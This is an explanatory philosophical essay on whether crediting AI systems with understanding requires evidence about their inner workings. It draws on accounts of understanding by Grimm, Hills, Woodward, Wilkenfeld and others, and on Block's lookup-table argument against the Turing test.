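# Whether attributing understanding to AI systems requires evidence from their architecture

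## What is being asked when someone asks whether an AI system understands?

Philosophers, cognitive scientists and computer scientists disagree about whether artificial systems, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, can understand a language, a subject or a person, and about how anyone could tell. Much of the disagreement is about evidence. Some researchers think good enough behaviour justifies crediting a system with understanding. Others think one must also know how the system produces that behaviour, from its design, inner workings or training.

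Huili Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026), in *Machine understanding*, a review in the journal Trends in Cognitive Sciences, introduce the problem with two imaginary programs. Both take a number of seconds and return the distance that a dropped object falls in that time. LOOK-UP holds a table of measurements and returns the entry for the time it receives. EQUATION has no table and computes

d = ½ × g × t²

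where d is the distance, t the time and g the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second per second. On a particular test LOOK-UP returns the right distance for 83% of the inputs and EQUATION for 76%.

EQUATION is slightly inaccurate because its formula ignores air resistance. For three seconds it gives ½ × 9.8 × 9 = 44.1 metres. A real ball falls slightly less far, so LOOK-UP is more accurate if its table contains the measured distance. But if the input is 2.5 seconds and the table has entries only for whole seconds, LOOK-UP has nothing to return, while EQUATION returns ½ × 9.8 × 6.25 = 30.6 metres, which is close enough for a dense object. A programmer could patch LOOK-UP to average the neighbouring entries, but the average of 19.6 metres (two seconds) and 44.1 metres (three seconds) is about 31.9, more than a metre too high. Averaging would be accurate only if distance grew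 at a constant rate, and it grows with the square of the time.

Huili Chen et al. imagine two scientists who agree on the facts about two programs, LOOK-UP and EQUATION, but disagree about which understands falling better. Dr Benchmark chooses LOOK-UP because he or she thinks performance on the test is at least part of what understanding is. Dr Decode thinks performance is only an indirect sign of understanding, and chooses EQUATION because its internal structure captures the relation between time and distance that produced the measurements. More data about the programs will not end this dispute, because the scientists disagree about what *constitutes* understanding and therefore about what is merely *evidence for* it.

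Even someone who thinks understanding is purely a matter of ability needs this distinction, because a score on one test is not an ability. The 83% depends on which times the examiner happened to choose. LOOK-UP would have lost if the test had included more times missing from its table, so someone who holds this view can also side with EQUATION without looking at the code. Huili Chen et al. observe that researchers mostly use benchmarks this way, as samples of something broader than the problems in them, and that the step from sample to conclusion can take a lot for granted. GPT-4 scored within the top 10% on the American bar exam. A law graduate with that score usually also has relevant experience and can handle new cases. GPT-4 has no legal experience, and whether it can handle new cases is the question in doubt, so inferring that ability from its score requires a separate argument.

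### Which system, and understanding of what?

"Does AI understand?" leaves open which system is meant and what it is supposed to understand. Huili Chen et al. replace it with "Does S understand T?", where S is the system and T is the target, and they distinguish four levels at which someone might specify S.

| Level | What S is | A question about AI | A parallel about people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base system | A technique or design, before training | Do transformer-based language models understand language? | Do human beings, as a species, understand language? |
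| Trained system | One or more base systems after training, with learning frozen | Does GPT-3.5 understand English? | Do graduates of a particular language institute understand English? |
| Embedded system | A trained system with access to tools, the internet or human guidance | Does GPT-4 understand logic problems when a person prompts it step by step? | Do graduates with pencil and paper understand first-order logic? |
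| Distributed system | The trained system and its resources, or several systems, as one unit | Do GPT-4 and the person prompting it jointly understand logic problems? | Does the scientific community understand consciousness? |

In an embedded system, the model gets help but any understanding is still its own, whereas a distributed system might understand something that none of its parts understands alone. Whether a system is treated as embedded or distributed can therefore change the answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), a textbook on models that act through software tools, describes a case from the cooperative card game Hanabi in which added steps of explicit reasoning and verification turned failed coordination into reasonable play. It may then be true that the system can coordinate even though the model cannot. Commercial products complicate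 the question further, since one product name can cover several models and the software that routes questions among them.

T must be specified with the same care. EQUATION does well for a dense object over a short drop but very badly for a feather. One might credit it with some understanding of free fall in a vacuum but hesitate to say it understands falling objects in general. If LOOK-UP's entries come from real measurements, they reflect air resistance, which EQUATION leaves out, but that is a weak reason to say that LOOK-UP understands gravity.

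### How a language model works

LOOK-UP and EQUATION are easy to tell apart because their imaginary programmers wrote them differently. Nobody writes a language model's procedures by hand, so it is much harder to say which of the two programs a model resembles.

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the example of "unhappiness", which one common scheme splits into "un", "h" and "appiness", numbered 359, 71 and 66291. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers that can encode the token's possible meanings. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention adds information from other tokens in the text, and a small network then transforms each vector separately. The vector for "bat" might at first encode both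 the animal and the sports equipment, then only the equipment once attention has added information from an earlier "baseball". After the last layer, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

What the layers do to the vectors depends on the model's weights, adjustable numbers of which the largest models have more than a trillion. They start out random. During pretraining the model receives enormous quantities of text, and an automatic procedure adjusts the weights so that the tokens that really came next get higher probabilities. In symbols, training pushes up the sum

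Σ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁; Θ)

where uᵢ is the token at position i, k is how many earlier tokens the model can use, and Θ stands for the weights. If the model gave the right token a probability of 0.5, that token adds about −0.7 to the sum. At a probability of 0.01 it adds −4.6, so the procedure penalises confident mistakes heavily. Pretraining yields a model that continues text. Developers then train it further on examples of instructions with good answers, and on human ratings of its outputs, until it behaves like an assistant. In ordinary use the weights no longer change.

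No one ever enters the rule d = ½gt² into the model. If a model correctly answers questions about falling objects, its weights may store many particular answers, carry out something like the formula, or do some of both. The description in the last two paragraphs fits all three cases.

### Three things that people call architecture

Engineers use "architecture" to mean the general design of a system, which they choose before training. For most language models, this is the transformer, with its layers of attention and small networks. In arguments about understanding, people often also use the word for the *learned mechanism*, which is the particular computation a model has learned to carry out, and for the *training history*, which is the data and procedure that shaped the model.

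Small networks trained on clock arithmetic can learn different mechanisms for the same task, even when they share a broad design. The task is to add numbers that wrap around, so that 8 + 6 = 2 on a twelve-hour dial. Earlier work had found networks that treat each number as an angle, add the angles and read off the result. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong and colleagues (2023) found that other networks use a "Pizza" method, which works from the midpoint between the two numbers on the dial. For example, the midpoint of 6 and 8 and the midpoint of 5 and 9 lie on the same line through the centre, and both pairs add up to 2. Networks switched sharply between the methods as the experimenters varied the networks' width and how strongly they relied on attention. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that both methods can exist in one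 network, but also argues that they are versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. The number of mechanisms therefore depends partly on how finely one describes them, but on either count, knowing the task and the broad design was not enough to know what a given network did.

A system's training history is also distinct from its mechanism. Huili Chen et al. imagine an AI therapist that has learned about a patient, Alex, over many conversations. Talking to a different but very similar Alex would have left the system in exactly the same internal state, so anyone who says that it understands only the Alex it has met is relying on its history. History also matters when interpreting test results, because a high score may show only memorisation if the questions and answers were in the training text.

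Two recent arguments about the internals of AI systems give opposite advice, largely because one concerns general design and training and the other concerns the learned mechanism. Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to Nature, argues that we already know the operating principles of language models, namely statistical optimisation of token prediction, and that these explain the models' behaviour without any appeal to understanding. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, accept such descriptions as correct but find them far too coarse. A full mathematical account of a model applies equally when the model gives a good diagnosis and when it gives a ludicrous one, and does not by itself reveal whether the model used a robust procedure or a fragile shortcut. Queloz and Beckmann are right on this point. "A network optimised for clock arithmetic"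 is true of both the Clock and the Pizza, just as "a program that predicts distances" is true of both LOOK-UP and EQUATION, so neither description distinguishes between the two systems it covers.

*Evidence from the inside* covers evidence about a system's general design and about its learned mechanisms, whereas *behavioural evidence* comes from what the system does when given inputs. *Mechanistic evidence* is the part of evidence from the inside that concerns learned mechanisms. It is strongest when researchers change an internal state and the behaviour changes as they predicted. Van Duijn and colleagues consider such evidence the best support for claims about machine cognition, but scarce, partly because it requires access to a model's weights.

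### Three readings of the requirement

The claim that attributing understanding requires evidence from the architecture can now mean at least three things.

1. The *constitutive claim*: understanding consists partly in inner processing. Dr Decode holds this. On this view a system with the wrong processing lacks understanding however well it performs, which is the usual moral of the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary machine that converses by looking up stored replies.
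2. The *strict evidential claim*: nobody is justified in attributing understanding to a system without evidence from the inside.
3. The *modest evidential claim*: evidence from the inside helps, and may overturn a verdict, but behaviour can be enough to justify one.

The constitutive claim, that understanding is partly a matter of what goes on inside, does not imply the strict evidential claim, that one has to look inside to attribute it. A metal is gold because of the number of protons in its atoms, but goldsmiths could identify gold by its weight and its resistance to acid long before anyone had heard of protons. People provide a stronger example. Suppose that a pupil's understanding of fractions consists in certain processes in the brain. A teacher who has never seen a brain scan can still be justified in thinking that the pupil understands fractions, based on the pupil's answers, mistakes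 and explanations.

Eddy Keming Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) use the comparison with people to argue in favour of machines in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a commentary in Nature. They write about general intelligence, but their reasoning also applies to understanding. In passages that appear in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they argue that no single test is decisive, that evidence accumulates, and that people credit one another with general intelligence on much weaker evidence. In a letter replying to them, Vannacci calls the symmetry between people and language models fictitious because, he says, the known mechanism of the models supplies a rival explanation of their behaviour, while no such explanation is available for people.

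Even with this reply, the strict evidential claim does not follow from the constitutive one without a further premise, that a machine's behaviour is a poor guide to its inner processing in a way that a person's is not. Queloz and Beckmann give a reason to believe something like this premise. They argue that in people the abilities associated with understanding mostly occur together, so that someone who can explain a thing can usually also predict it and reason about changes to it, but that this holds much less reliably in language models. Their example is a doctor who asks a model about a puzzling case. The model scores 95% on a diagnostic benchmark, but she needs to know whether to trust it about this patient. To check its record on similar cases, she would have to know which cases are similar, and that depends on the disease she is trying to identify. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*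 (2026), which proposes a method for judging claims about AI cognition, takes a related position. Because systems with very different internal workings can produce the same outputs, it treats successful output as only one component of the evidence, at least for competence in the human sense.

One can also hold the strict evidential claim and reject the constitutive one. Someone might think that understanding is just a broad ability, but not trust any finite set of tests to establish it, because the training data may have contained the answers. For that person, the mechanism matters as evidence of how the system will behave in untested cases.

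Behaviour can be a clue to mechanism. The question about 2.5 seconds revealed that LOOK-UP relied on a table, without anyone opening the program. A larger table, with an entry for every tenth of a second, would have given the right answer to that question but failed at 2.55. How much an examiner can learn by asking further questions depends on how large a table, or how good a set of shortcuts, the system could realistically contain.

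## What do philosophers take understanding to be?

Most philosophical accounts start from the idea that to understand something is to grasp how its parts are connected. This takes more than knowing a fact, since a person can know that it is raining just by looking out of the window, with no idea why it is raining or when it will stop. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) points out that we understand even a spilled cup of coffee by connecting it with something else, such as the knee that knocked the table. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, find the same idea in Wittgenstein, who wrote of "seeing connections", and in the Latin roots of "comprehension", which mean "seizing together".

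Understanding comes in degrees, since a person can grasp more or fewer connections. Grimm, in *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes*, gives the example of a cook whose eyes water while chopping onions. The cook understands why, knowing that the cause is the onions and not the time of day. Someone who knows which sulphur compounds the knife releases understands it better, and can predict that another vegetable with the same compounds would have the same effect. Grimm thinks it would be wrong to deny that the cook has any understanding. If the cook's explanation is too shallow to count, the chemical one may be too, because physics explains the chemistry, and people would then understand almost nothing.

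### A language, a reason and a subject

A person can understand a language, understand why something happened, or understand a whole subject, such as the American Civil War. Someone can have one of these kinds of understanding without another. A fluent English speaker understands the sentence "the moon's gravity causes the tides" but may not know why there are usually two high tides a day, and an oceanographer who understands the tides well may speak no English.

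Most philosophical accounts of understanding are about understanding why something is so or understanding a subject. Wilkenfeld, in *Understanding as Compression*, tries to cover people, paintings, laws and theories with a single account, but sets languages aside as a possible special case. So an account of understanding why something is so does not necessarily explain what it would take for a language model to understand English. The best-known starting point for that question is Wittgenstein's idea that the meaning of a word is its use. Huili Chen et al. describe how this idea extends to understanding, so that someone understands "bottle" if they can use the word appropriately in different contexts. Wittgenstein denied that this requires any particular representation in the head. People who accept his view can still disagree about whether a system that has never had contact with a bottle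 uses the word as people do.

### Knowing causes and grasping connections

On a view that goes back to Aristotle, a person who knows that an eclipse happened comes to understand why it happened by learning its cause. Duncan Pritchard tries to refute this view with an example. A fire chief tells a young boy that his house burned down because of faulty wiring. The boy believes the chief, who is a reliable source, so he knows the cause. But he has no idea how faulty wiring could start a fire, so Pritchard concludes that he does not understand why his house burned down.

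Grimm replies that the boy might know that faulty wiring caused the fire in either of two ways. He might accept the sentence and be ready to repeat it to his friends. Or he might see that the fire depended on the wiring, so that with sound wires the house would still be standing. In the second case, Grimm says, the boy does understand, though less than the fire chief. He has grasped a relation in the world, not only a sentence about it. The relation need not be causal in the everyday sense. Xanthippe became a widow because Socrates died, but his death did not push or pull on her. Grimm is therefore willing to speak of knowledge of dependence instead of knowledge of causes.

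Kareem Khalifa defends a plainer view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that to understand why something is so is to know a correct explanation of it. Khalifa agrees that this involves abilities but thinks they are nothing special, because scientists already use them to test explanations and reject bad ones. Bradford Skow objects that someone can know that litmus paper turned red because it touched acid without understanding why it turned red, since they may have no idea how acid does this. But the same objection would count against the cook and the onions. Once we allow that understanding has degrees, much of this disagreement is about how much of it someone needs before the word applies.

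Jonathan Kvanvig holds that to understand a subject is to grasp "explanatory and conceptual connections between various pieces of information". The information has to be true, but how the person came by it matters much less than how the pieces fit together. He therefore disagrees with those who take understanding to be a kind of knowledge, since a belief that is true only by luck is not usually knowledge.

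### Being able to do something with what one knows

In an example from Alison Hills, eating meat is wrong because modern farming makes animals suffer, and someone believes both the claim and the reason on good authority. This person might have no answer when asked about fish, or about animals reared in better conditions. Hills concludes that they do not understand why eating meat is wrong. Understanding requires what Hills calls cognitive control over the relation between the claim and the reason, which includes being able to follow an explanation, give one, and draw the right conclusion in similar cases.

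James Woodward's test is whether someone can answer the question "what if things had been different?". Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?*, uses it to explain what "grasping" adds to belief. In Grimm's example, all the gauges in his car go dead, and a mechanic tells him that the cause is a bad ignition switch. He has excellent reason to believe this but cannot see how a switch could have that effect. He could accept more facts from the mechanic on trust and still not grasp how the gauges depend on the switch. On Woodward's test, he lacks the ability to say what would happen to the gauges if various things about the switch or the wiring were different. The test also explains why people value understanding so much, because someone who can answer such questions knows what to change to get what they want.

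Henk de Regt (2015), in *Scientific understanding*, holds that scientists understand a phenomenon when they can use a theory to predict how a system will behave. The theory must be intelligible to them, and one sign of this is that they can recognise its characteristic consequences without calculating them exactly. For example, someone familiar with the theory that gases consist of moving molecules can see that heating a sealed container will raise the pressure, since faster molecules hit the walls harder and more often. Different scientists find different theories intelligible, and de Regt and Dieks (2003), in *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding*, hold that which theories are intelligible depends on context and can change over time.

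### Understanding as compression

Wilkenfeld describes a fellow graduate student who memorised an entire logic proof so that he could write it out quickly in an exam. If he had forgotten even a trivial line, he would have been lost. An experienced logician probably could not recite the proof, but remembers its main idea and the rules of the system, and can work out the rest. Wilkenfeld takes understanding to consist in this ability, so one person understands a thing better than another to the extent that they can generate more useful information about it from a smaller accurate representation. What counts as useful depends on the context. For example, knowing which fonts a logic textbook uses does not help someone understand logic.

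Wilkenfeld borrows a measure of compression from statistics, called minimum description length. The best hypothesis H about some data D is the one that makes

L(H) + L(D | H)

as small as possible, where L(H) is the length of the hypothesis and L(D | H) is the length of whatever one still has to write down to recover the data once one has it. A thousand digits that alternate between 0 and 1 need only a short rule and the first digit. If the digits are random, no rule helps, and one has to store nearly all of them.

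The measure sometimes favours an unexpected hypothesis. Wilkenfeld considers 22 data points scattered around a quadratic curve. A tenth-degree polynomial has more coefficients than a quadratic, but it follows the scatter so closely that it can give a shorter total description of those 22 points. It would predict new points badly because it fits the random errors as well as the pattern. Wilkenfeld accepts that the polynomial would give a better understanding of these data alone, but holds that someone who wanted to understand the world that produced them should keep the quadratic. This seems right, but it means that we can learn little about a system's understanding from a measure of compression until we specify what the system is supposed to understand.

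Wilkenfeld's account is also explicitly about persons. A computer might shorten a proof by spotting repeated strings of symbols, but Wilkenfeld does not think such compression generally amounts to understanding. His reason is that we care about understanding as it exists in people. Anyone applying the account to machines would have to drop that restriction and find another way to say which kinds of compression count.

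### Model-based and ability-based accounts

Huili Chen et al. sort accounts of understanding into two families. On *model-based* accounts, understanding consists in having the right internal representations or processes, while on *ability-based* accounts it consists in being able to do certain things, whatever the internal workings. Either kind can also require the right causal history, the right conscious experience, or both.

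Accounts of understanding based on internal models and those based on abilities face different problems. Suppose brain research found that someone's brain encodes information corresponding to Newton's law of gravitation, but this person constantly misapplies the law. We would hesitate to say that they understand it, so an internal model seems not to be enough if it doesn't guide how the person applies the law. Ability-based accounts face the same problem as the benchmarks discussed earlier, because someone has to decide how general an ability a finite number of performances reveals.

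Huili Chen et al. classify accounts that treat understanding as knowledge as model-based, and they place Wilkenfeld's account between the families. The other placements below follow from their definitions. In the last column, "constitutive" means that inner workings are part of what understanding is, and "indirect" means that they are only a clue to something else.

| Account | Family | What would support an attribution | Role of inner workings |
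|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of causes or dependence (Grimm) | Model-based, with an ability built in | Right answers when conditions change; an internal state that tracks the dependence | Partly constitutive |
| Knowledge of a correct explanation (Khalifa) | Model-based | A correct explanation, believed for good reasons | Constitutive if beliefs are inner states; indirect if behaviour settles what a system believes |
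| Grasp of connections (Kvanvig) | Model-based | True information that the system links together | Constitutive |
| Following and giving explanations (Hills) | Ability-based | New explanations; sound verdicts on similar cases | Indirect |
| Answering "what if?" questions (Woodward) | Ability-based | Right answers about changes the system has not met before | Indirect |
| Skill in using a theory (de Regt) | Ability-based | Sound predictions without exact calculation | Mostly indirect |
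| Compression (Wilkenfeld) | Both | A lot of useful information from a small store | Partly constitutive |
| *Added:* the right causal history | Either | Records of the data, the training and any contact with the target | Mostly irrelevant |
| *Added:* the right experience | Either | Unclear, since there is no accepted measure of experience | Disputed |

### Does "grasping" bring inner states back in?

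The line between the families is less clear than the table suggests, because both use the word "grasp", which sounds like something that happens in a mind. In work that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, Grimm compares what a person grasps to a map of causes, in which each point is a quantity that can take different values and each arrow shows what depends on what. To grasp such a map, a person must be able to change a value at one point and follow the effects along the arrows, not just store the map like a photograph. This describes both an inner representation and an ability, and Grimm does not seem to think that either is enough without the other.

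An ability theorist can accept that something inside a system must explain what it can do. Glass and ice are both fragile because of how their molecules are bonded, though the bonds are quite different. Fragility therefore requires some inner structure, but no particular one. Similarly, Hills and Woodward can say that anything that understands must have some inner organisation that makes the right answers possible, and leave psychologists or engineers to find out what it is. Evidence about that organisation would still be useful, for example in predicting how a system will answer questions it hasn't been asked yet.

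De Regt's criterion is harder to apply without considering inner processing. It requires that scientists can see what follows from a theory *without performing exact calculations*, so it partly concerns how they reach the answer. It is usually easy to tell whether a person has done exact calculations, because they take time and paper. A machine can do them in a fraction of a second and show only the result, so applying the criterion to a machine as it stands would require knowing something about its processing. Dropping the restriction and requiring only correct predictions would avoid this, but a program that calculates blindly might then pass.

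Model-based accounts need not require a system to contain something like an explicit formula. John Greco distinguishes the *object* of understanding, such as the layout of Manhattan, from the *vehicle* by which someone grasps it, such as a map. Some philosophers think that mental representations are not the only vehicles, and that a person can grasp how a device works by handling it and finding out how each part affects the others. If so, failing to find a formula inside a system would not prove that it lacks understanding, even on an account on which a system's internals matter.

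### Does it matter where the understanding came from?

Kvanvig imagines a reader who learns from a history of the Comanches why they dominated the southern plains of North America. The book is accurate, but most of the other books within reach are full of errors, and the reader could easily have chosen one of those. Kvanvig concludes that the reader has understanding without knowledge, because luck rules out knowledge but not understanding.

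Grimm thinks the case runs together two kinds of luck. If the author made everything up and happened to be right, then the author does not understand why the Comanches dominated the plains, and it is hard to see how readers could get that understanding from the book. If the author was a careful expert and the reader was merely lucky to pick up this book, Grimm is willing to grant the reader understanding, but he thinks most of us would grant knowledge as well. John Hawthorne describes six children who each look up the capital of Austria in a different book, only one of which is correct. Asked which child knows the capital, people tend to name the one whose book says Vienna. Pritchard and Hills hold a position in between, on which a lucky choice among sources can prevent knowledge without preventing understanding, but a source that is right only by accident prevents both.

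This argument concerns whether information came from a reliable source, whereas the causal-history requirement in Huili Chen et al. concerns what a system's states are *about*. Their example is a program, trained on labelled photographs, that assigns a picture to "class 949". One can learn that class 949 is strawberries by finding out what was in the photographs and what the people who labelled them meant. A case from Grimm raises both issues. Lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces an exact copy of an accurate book about the Comanches. He thinks its readers would learn how a story fits together, or how some possible tribe might have lived, but would understand nothing about the actual Comanches.

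Kvanvig can reply that these readers would answer every question about the Comanches correctly. A purely ability-based account would count them as understanding, so anyone who shares Grimm's judgment has to add a requirement about history. Mechanistic evidence would not help much either, because a reader of the swamp book and a reader of the ordinary one could be in the same inner state.

### Must what one understands be true?

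Grimm supports a truth requirement on understanding with the example of a refrigerator that has stopped working. Someone finds the cord unplugged and thinks this explains it. In fact a short circuit stopped the refrigerator, and somebody else pulled out the plug afterwards for fear of fire. The person who found the cord does not understand why the refrigerator stopped, however well their explanation seems to fit.

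The main evidence that understanding need not be entirely true comes from science, where people often understand things with the help of assumptions they know to be false. The ideal gas law leaves out the forces that molecules exert on one another at a distance, and economists assume perfectly rational agents. Catherine Elgin and Angela Potochnik conclude that understanding can depart from the truth in a way that knowledge cannot. De Regt also treats intelligibility, rather than truth, as the crucial condition for understanding. Michael Strevens replies that in examples like the gas law, the omitted forces make almost no difference to the behaviour being explained, and setting them to zero correctly represents them as irrelevant.

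Strevens's reply also explains why the refrigerator case is different. The mistake there is about the factor that made the difference. A reasonable requirement would be that a person must be right about what the outcome depends on but may simplify or leave out the rest. EQUATION, which leaves out air resistance, would meet this requirement for a dropped stone but not for a feather. Wilkenfeld requires accuracy but would give up that requirement if given a convincing argument against it.

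### Does understanding need consciousness?

Linda Zagzebski holds that one cannot understand something without understanding that one understands it. If so, anything that understands must be aware of its own state. One problem for this view is that a person who wrongly blames the plug for a refrigerator's failure may feel just as sure as someone who has found the real cause. Psychologists have found that people often think they understand how a bicycle or a helicopter works when they do not. De Regt concludes that the *feeling* of understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. But these cases are mainly evidence against relying on the feeling as a guide, and they leave open whether some kind of consciousness is necessary.

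The physicist Roger Penrose has said that understanding, in the ordinary sense of the word, requires some awareness, although he adds that he does not know what either word means (quoted in Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi, *Understanding without Consciousness*). John Searle argued for a similar conclusion with the story of a person who knows no Chinese but produces good Chinese replies by following a rulebook. Other philosophers start from cases where understanding seems to depend on experience. McSweeney, in *Understanding in Science and Philosophy*, considers the kind of grasp gained by Mary, an imaginary scientist who has lived in a black-and-white laboratory and sees a red rose for the first time. Even if she learns no new fact, she now has a grasp of redness that she lacked before. Stephen Turner makes a related point about a mother who tells her 13-year-old daughter that the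 girl does not know what love is. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy interprets the example, the daughter may have the concept of love, but without the experience she grasps it poorly and will apply it unreliably.

Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi argue that these views confuse meaning with conscious access to meaning. Their example is the mathematical idea of a group. Once mathematicians had defined it, many consequences followed that nobody had yet thought of, so the structure did not depend on anyone's experience of it. This is true, but an algebra textbook contains much of that structure without understanding it. Their case for machines therefore rests on a further claim, that language models respond to the structure of meaning and do not merely store symbols. They also appeal to Alan Turing, who pointed out that we judge other people's understanding from what they say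 and do, without access to their experience. Searle could accept this point about evidence and still maintain that understanding itself requires consciousness.

Huili Chen et al. suggest that experience may be needed to acquire understanding without being part of it. Perhaps only someone who has been in love can form a good internal model of love, but the understanding consists in the model and not in the feeling that led to it. A system that somehow acquired the same model by another route would then understand love as well. This will not satisfy people who insist that Mary learns something by seeing red, because they think no model can replace the experience. Their view is most plausible for colours, grief and love, and much less plausible for proofs or short circuits. Even with human affairs, critics of the idea that one must relive events to understand them have pointed out that people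 often live through things they cannot explain.

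## Is the right behaviour enough for understanding?

On an ability-based account, anything that can do the right things understands, whatever goes on inside it. Ned Block made the best-known argument against this idea by imagining a machine that converses perfectly well without thinking. He was arguing against a proposal that Alan Turing made in 1950.

Turing described a game in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, he considered the question whether machines can think "too meaningless" to discuss, and wanted to ask instead whether a computer could do well in this game. He took success as sufficient for thinking but not necessary, since a machine might think so differently from us that it would lose. Philosophers kept asking the original question, and Shieber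 (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, thinks they had good reason to. If someone proposed replacing that question with a test of calculating square roots, we would object that calculating square roots has too little to do with thinking. We therefore need some reason to believe that Turing's game has more to do with thinking than calculating square roots does.

### Repairing Turing's test

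In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block (1981) first improves the Turing test so that his objection will apply to the best version of it. If being intelligent simply meant passing the test, an intelligent machine could not fail because of a loose wire, and a stupid one could not pass by luck. Block therefore replaces passing with a *disposition* to pass, which a machine can have even if it fails on one occasion.

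The judge is another weak point, since some judges might reject a thinking machine for its odd style and others are easily impressed. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program of about two hundred lines that imitated a psychiatrist by reacting to key words. If someone typed that their father was afraid of everybody, ELIZA might ask what else came to mind when they thought of their father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Whether a machine thinks can hardly depend on how gullible people are, so Block drops the judge. He assumes for the sake of argument that someone can define which replies are *sensible*, though he doubts anyone could do this without already relying on the idea of intelligence.

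Block's last repair is to replace the disposition with a *capacity*, so that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. "Intelligence" here means having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than other people. A paralysed person, or a clever one pretending to be stupid, is not disposed to give sensible replies but still has the capacity to do so. Cases like these had already caused trouble for behaviourism, the view that mental states are only tendencies to behave in certain ways. A perfect actor could be in pain without showing it, or show all the signs of pain without feeling any. But it is hard to see how something unintelligent could pretend perfectly to be intelligent, so the usual counterexamples do not refute the repaired definition.

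### A machine that looks up its replies

Block then describes a machine that has this capacity. People can type only so much in an hour, and English has a finite number of words, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite, though enormous. Block imagines a team of programmers, with unlimited time and money, listing every such conversation in which one side's contributions are sensible. To keep the replies convincing, they write down what a particular person, such as Block's Aunt Bertha, would say.

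When someone types a sentence A, the machine finds all the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. When the person types C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and prints the fourth sentence of one of them. It continues like this until the hour is up.

1. The machine has the capacity to reply sensibly to anything that anyone could type within the hour.
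2. The machine is not intelligent. The intelligence in its replies is that of the programmers.
3. So the capacity to reply sensibly is not sufficient for intelligence.
4. A person could have the same capacity and be intelligent, so whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it.

The fourth step is the view Block calls psychologism. He compares the machine to a two-way radio, which also gives sensible replies when an intelligent person is at the other end. In both cases someone else does the thinking, but the machine's programmers did their thinking before the conversation started and never hear the questions.

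The argument concerns intelligence, but Block also gives a version about understanding. A person who knows only English might memorise responses in Chinese and so reply sensibly in a language they do not understand. (Searle draws a much stronger conclusion, about all computer programs, from his similar story of the rulebook, known as the Chinese room.) The argument also applies to behaviour other than typing. If a robot's eyes produce pictures made of a fixed number of black and white dots, it can receive only a finite number of picture sequences in a given time, and programmers could in principle store a suitable movement for each one.

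This is a problem for the ability-based accounts of Woodward and Hills. A complete table would contain good answers to all of Woodward's "what if?" questions and every explanation Hills could ask for that fits within the hour. A defender of these accounts must either credit the machine with understanding or add a condition on how a system arrives at its answers.

### How little the argument rules out

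Block's conclusion does not imply that an intelligent system must work the way human minds do. He asks us to imagine meeting Martians who behave just as we do. We trade with them, enjoy their films and publish in their journals. Then psychologists discover that Martian minds work very differently from ours. One species might reason directly with English sentences, for example, while the other first translates each sentence into a logical notation. Block thinks it would be crude chauvinism to conclude from this that the Martians are not intelligent.

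Psychologism is compatible with this verdict because it excludes only *some* kinds of processing and does not require all intelligent beings to share the same kind. Block admits that he cannot say much about what the lookup-table machine is missing, beyond a certain "richness" that may have to do with general principles of learning and problem solving. He does not think he needs to, because if a definition of life implied that paper clips were alive, we could reject it without having a better one.

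Anyone who uses the argument against language models therefore has to show more than that the models work differently from brains, since the Martians do too. Evidence that a model works like the table, or in some other way that we have an independent reason to exclude, would count against it.

*Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026) uses mental imagery as a real example of a psychological term whose application depends on processing. It cites estimates that about 4% of people have aphantasia, meaning they report little or no mental imagery. They can still do tasks for which others use imagery, such as working out how an object would look if rotated, though they tend to be slower and more accurate. We say that these people manage without imagery, not that they have an unusual kind of it. The article calls concepts like imagery "deep" because whether they apply depends on the mechanism.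 It suggests that belief and desire are "shallow", so they can apply to systems with very different mechanisms. If Block is right, intelligence is slightly deep, because one mechanism disqualifies a system but many others would do.

### Is the machine really unintelligent?

Block's argument depends on the second step, and he defends it against several objections. One objection is that if the machine's intelligence belongs to its programmers, the same must be true of every machine that people design. Block replies that a machine with general abilities to learn and solve problems would have its own intelligence, just as children have their own intelligence although their parents helped to produce it. But if the table machine makes a clever pun, one of the programmers already thought of that pun.

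In a footnote, however, Block says that the machine would be just as unintelligent if it had arisen by cosmic accident. Its answers could not then be credited to the intelligence of programmers, so the case against it would rest entirely on how elementary its processing is. This version is less persuasive than the one with Aunt Bertha, because the original machine looks stupid partly because we know its programmers did the thinking. But Block needs this version if his argument is to depend on the machine's processing and not on its history.

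Another objection is that Block has just given "intelligent" a new meaning. He answers with the story of Jones, who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by repeating each one's moves against the other, so that in effect they are playing each other. Once we know this, we stop admiring his chess, which suggests that our ordinary idea of intelligence already allows a good performance to mislead us. That seems right, but further behaviour would also expose Jones, because he would lose badly if he played one grandmaster alone. The story shows that some performances can mislead, but Block needs the stronger claim that everything a system could do might mislead.

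Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but argues that we can tell this from its linguistic behaviour. He concludes that the example actually supports a form of behaviourism, and cites Wittgenstein's view that, as far as psychology is concerned, there may be chaos inside.

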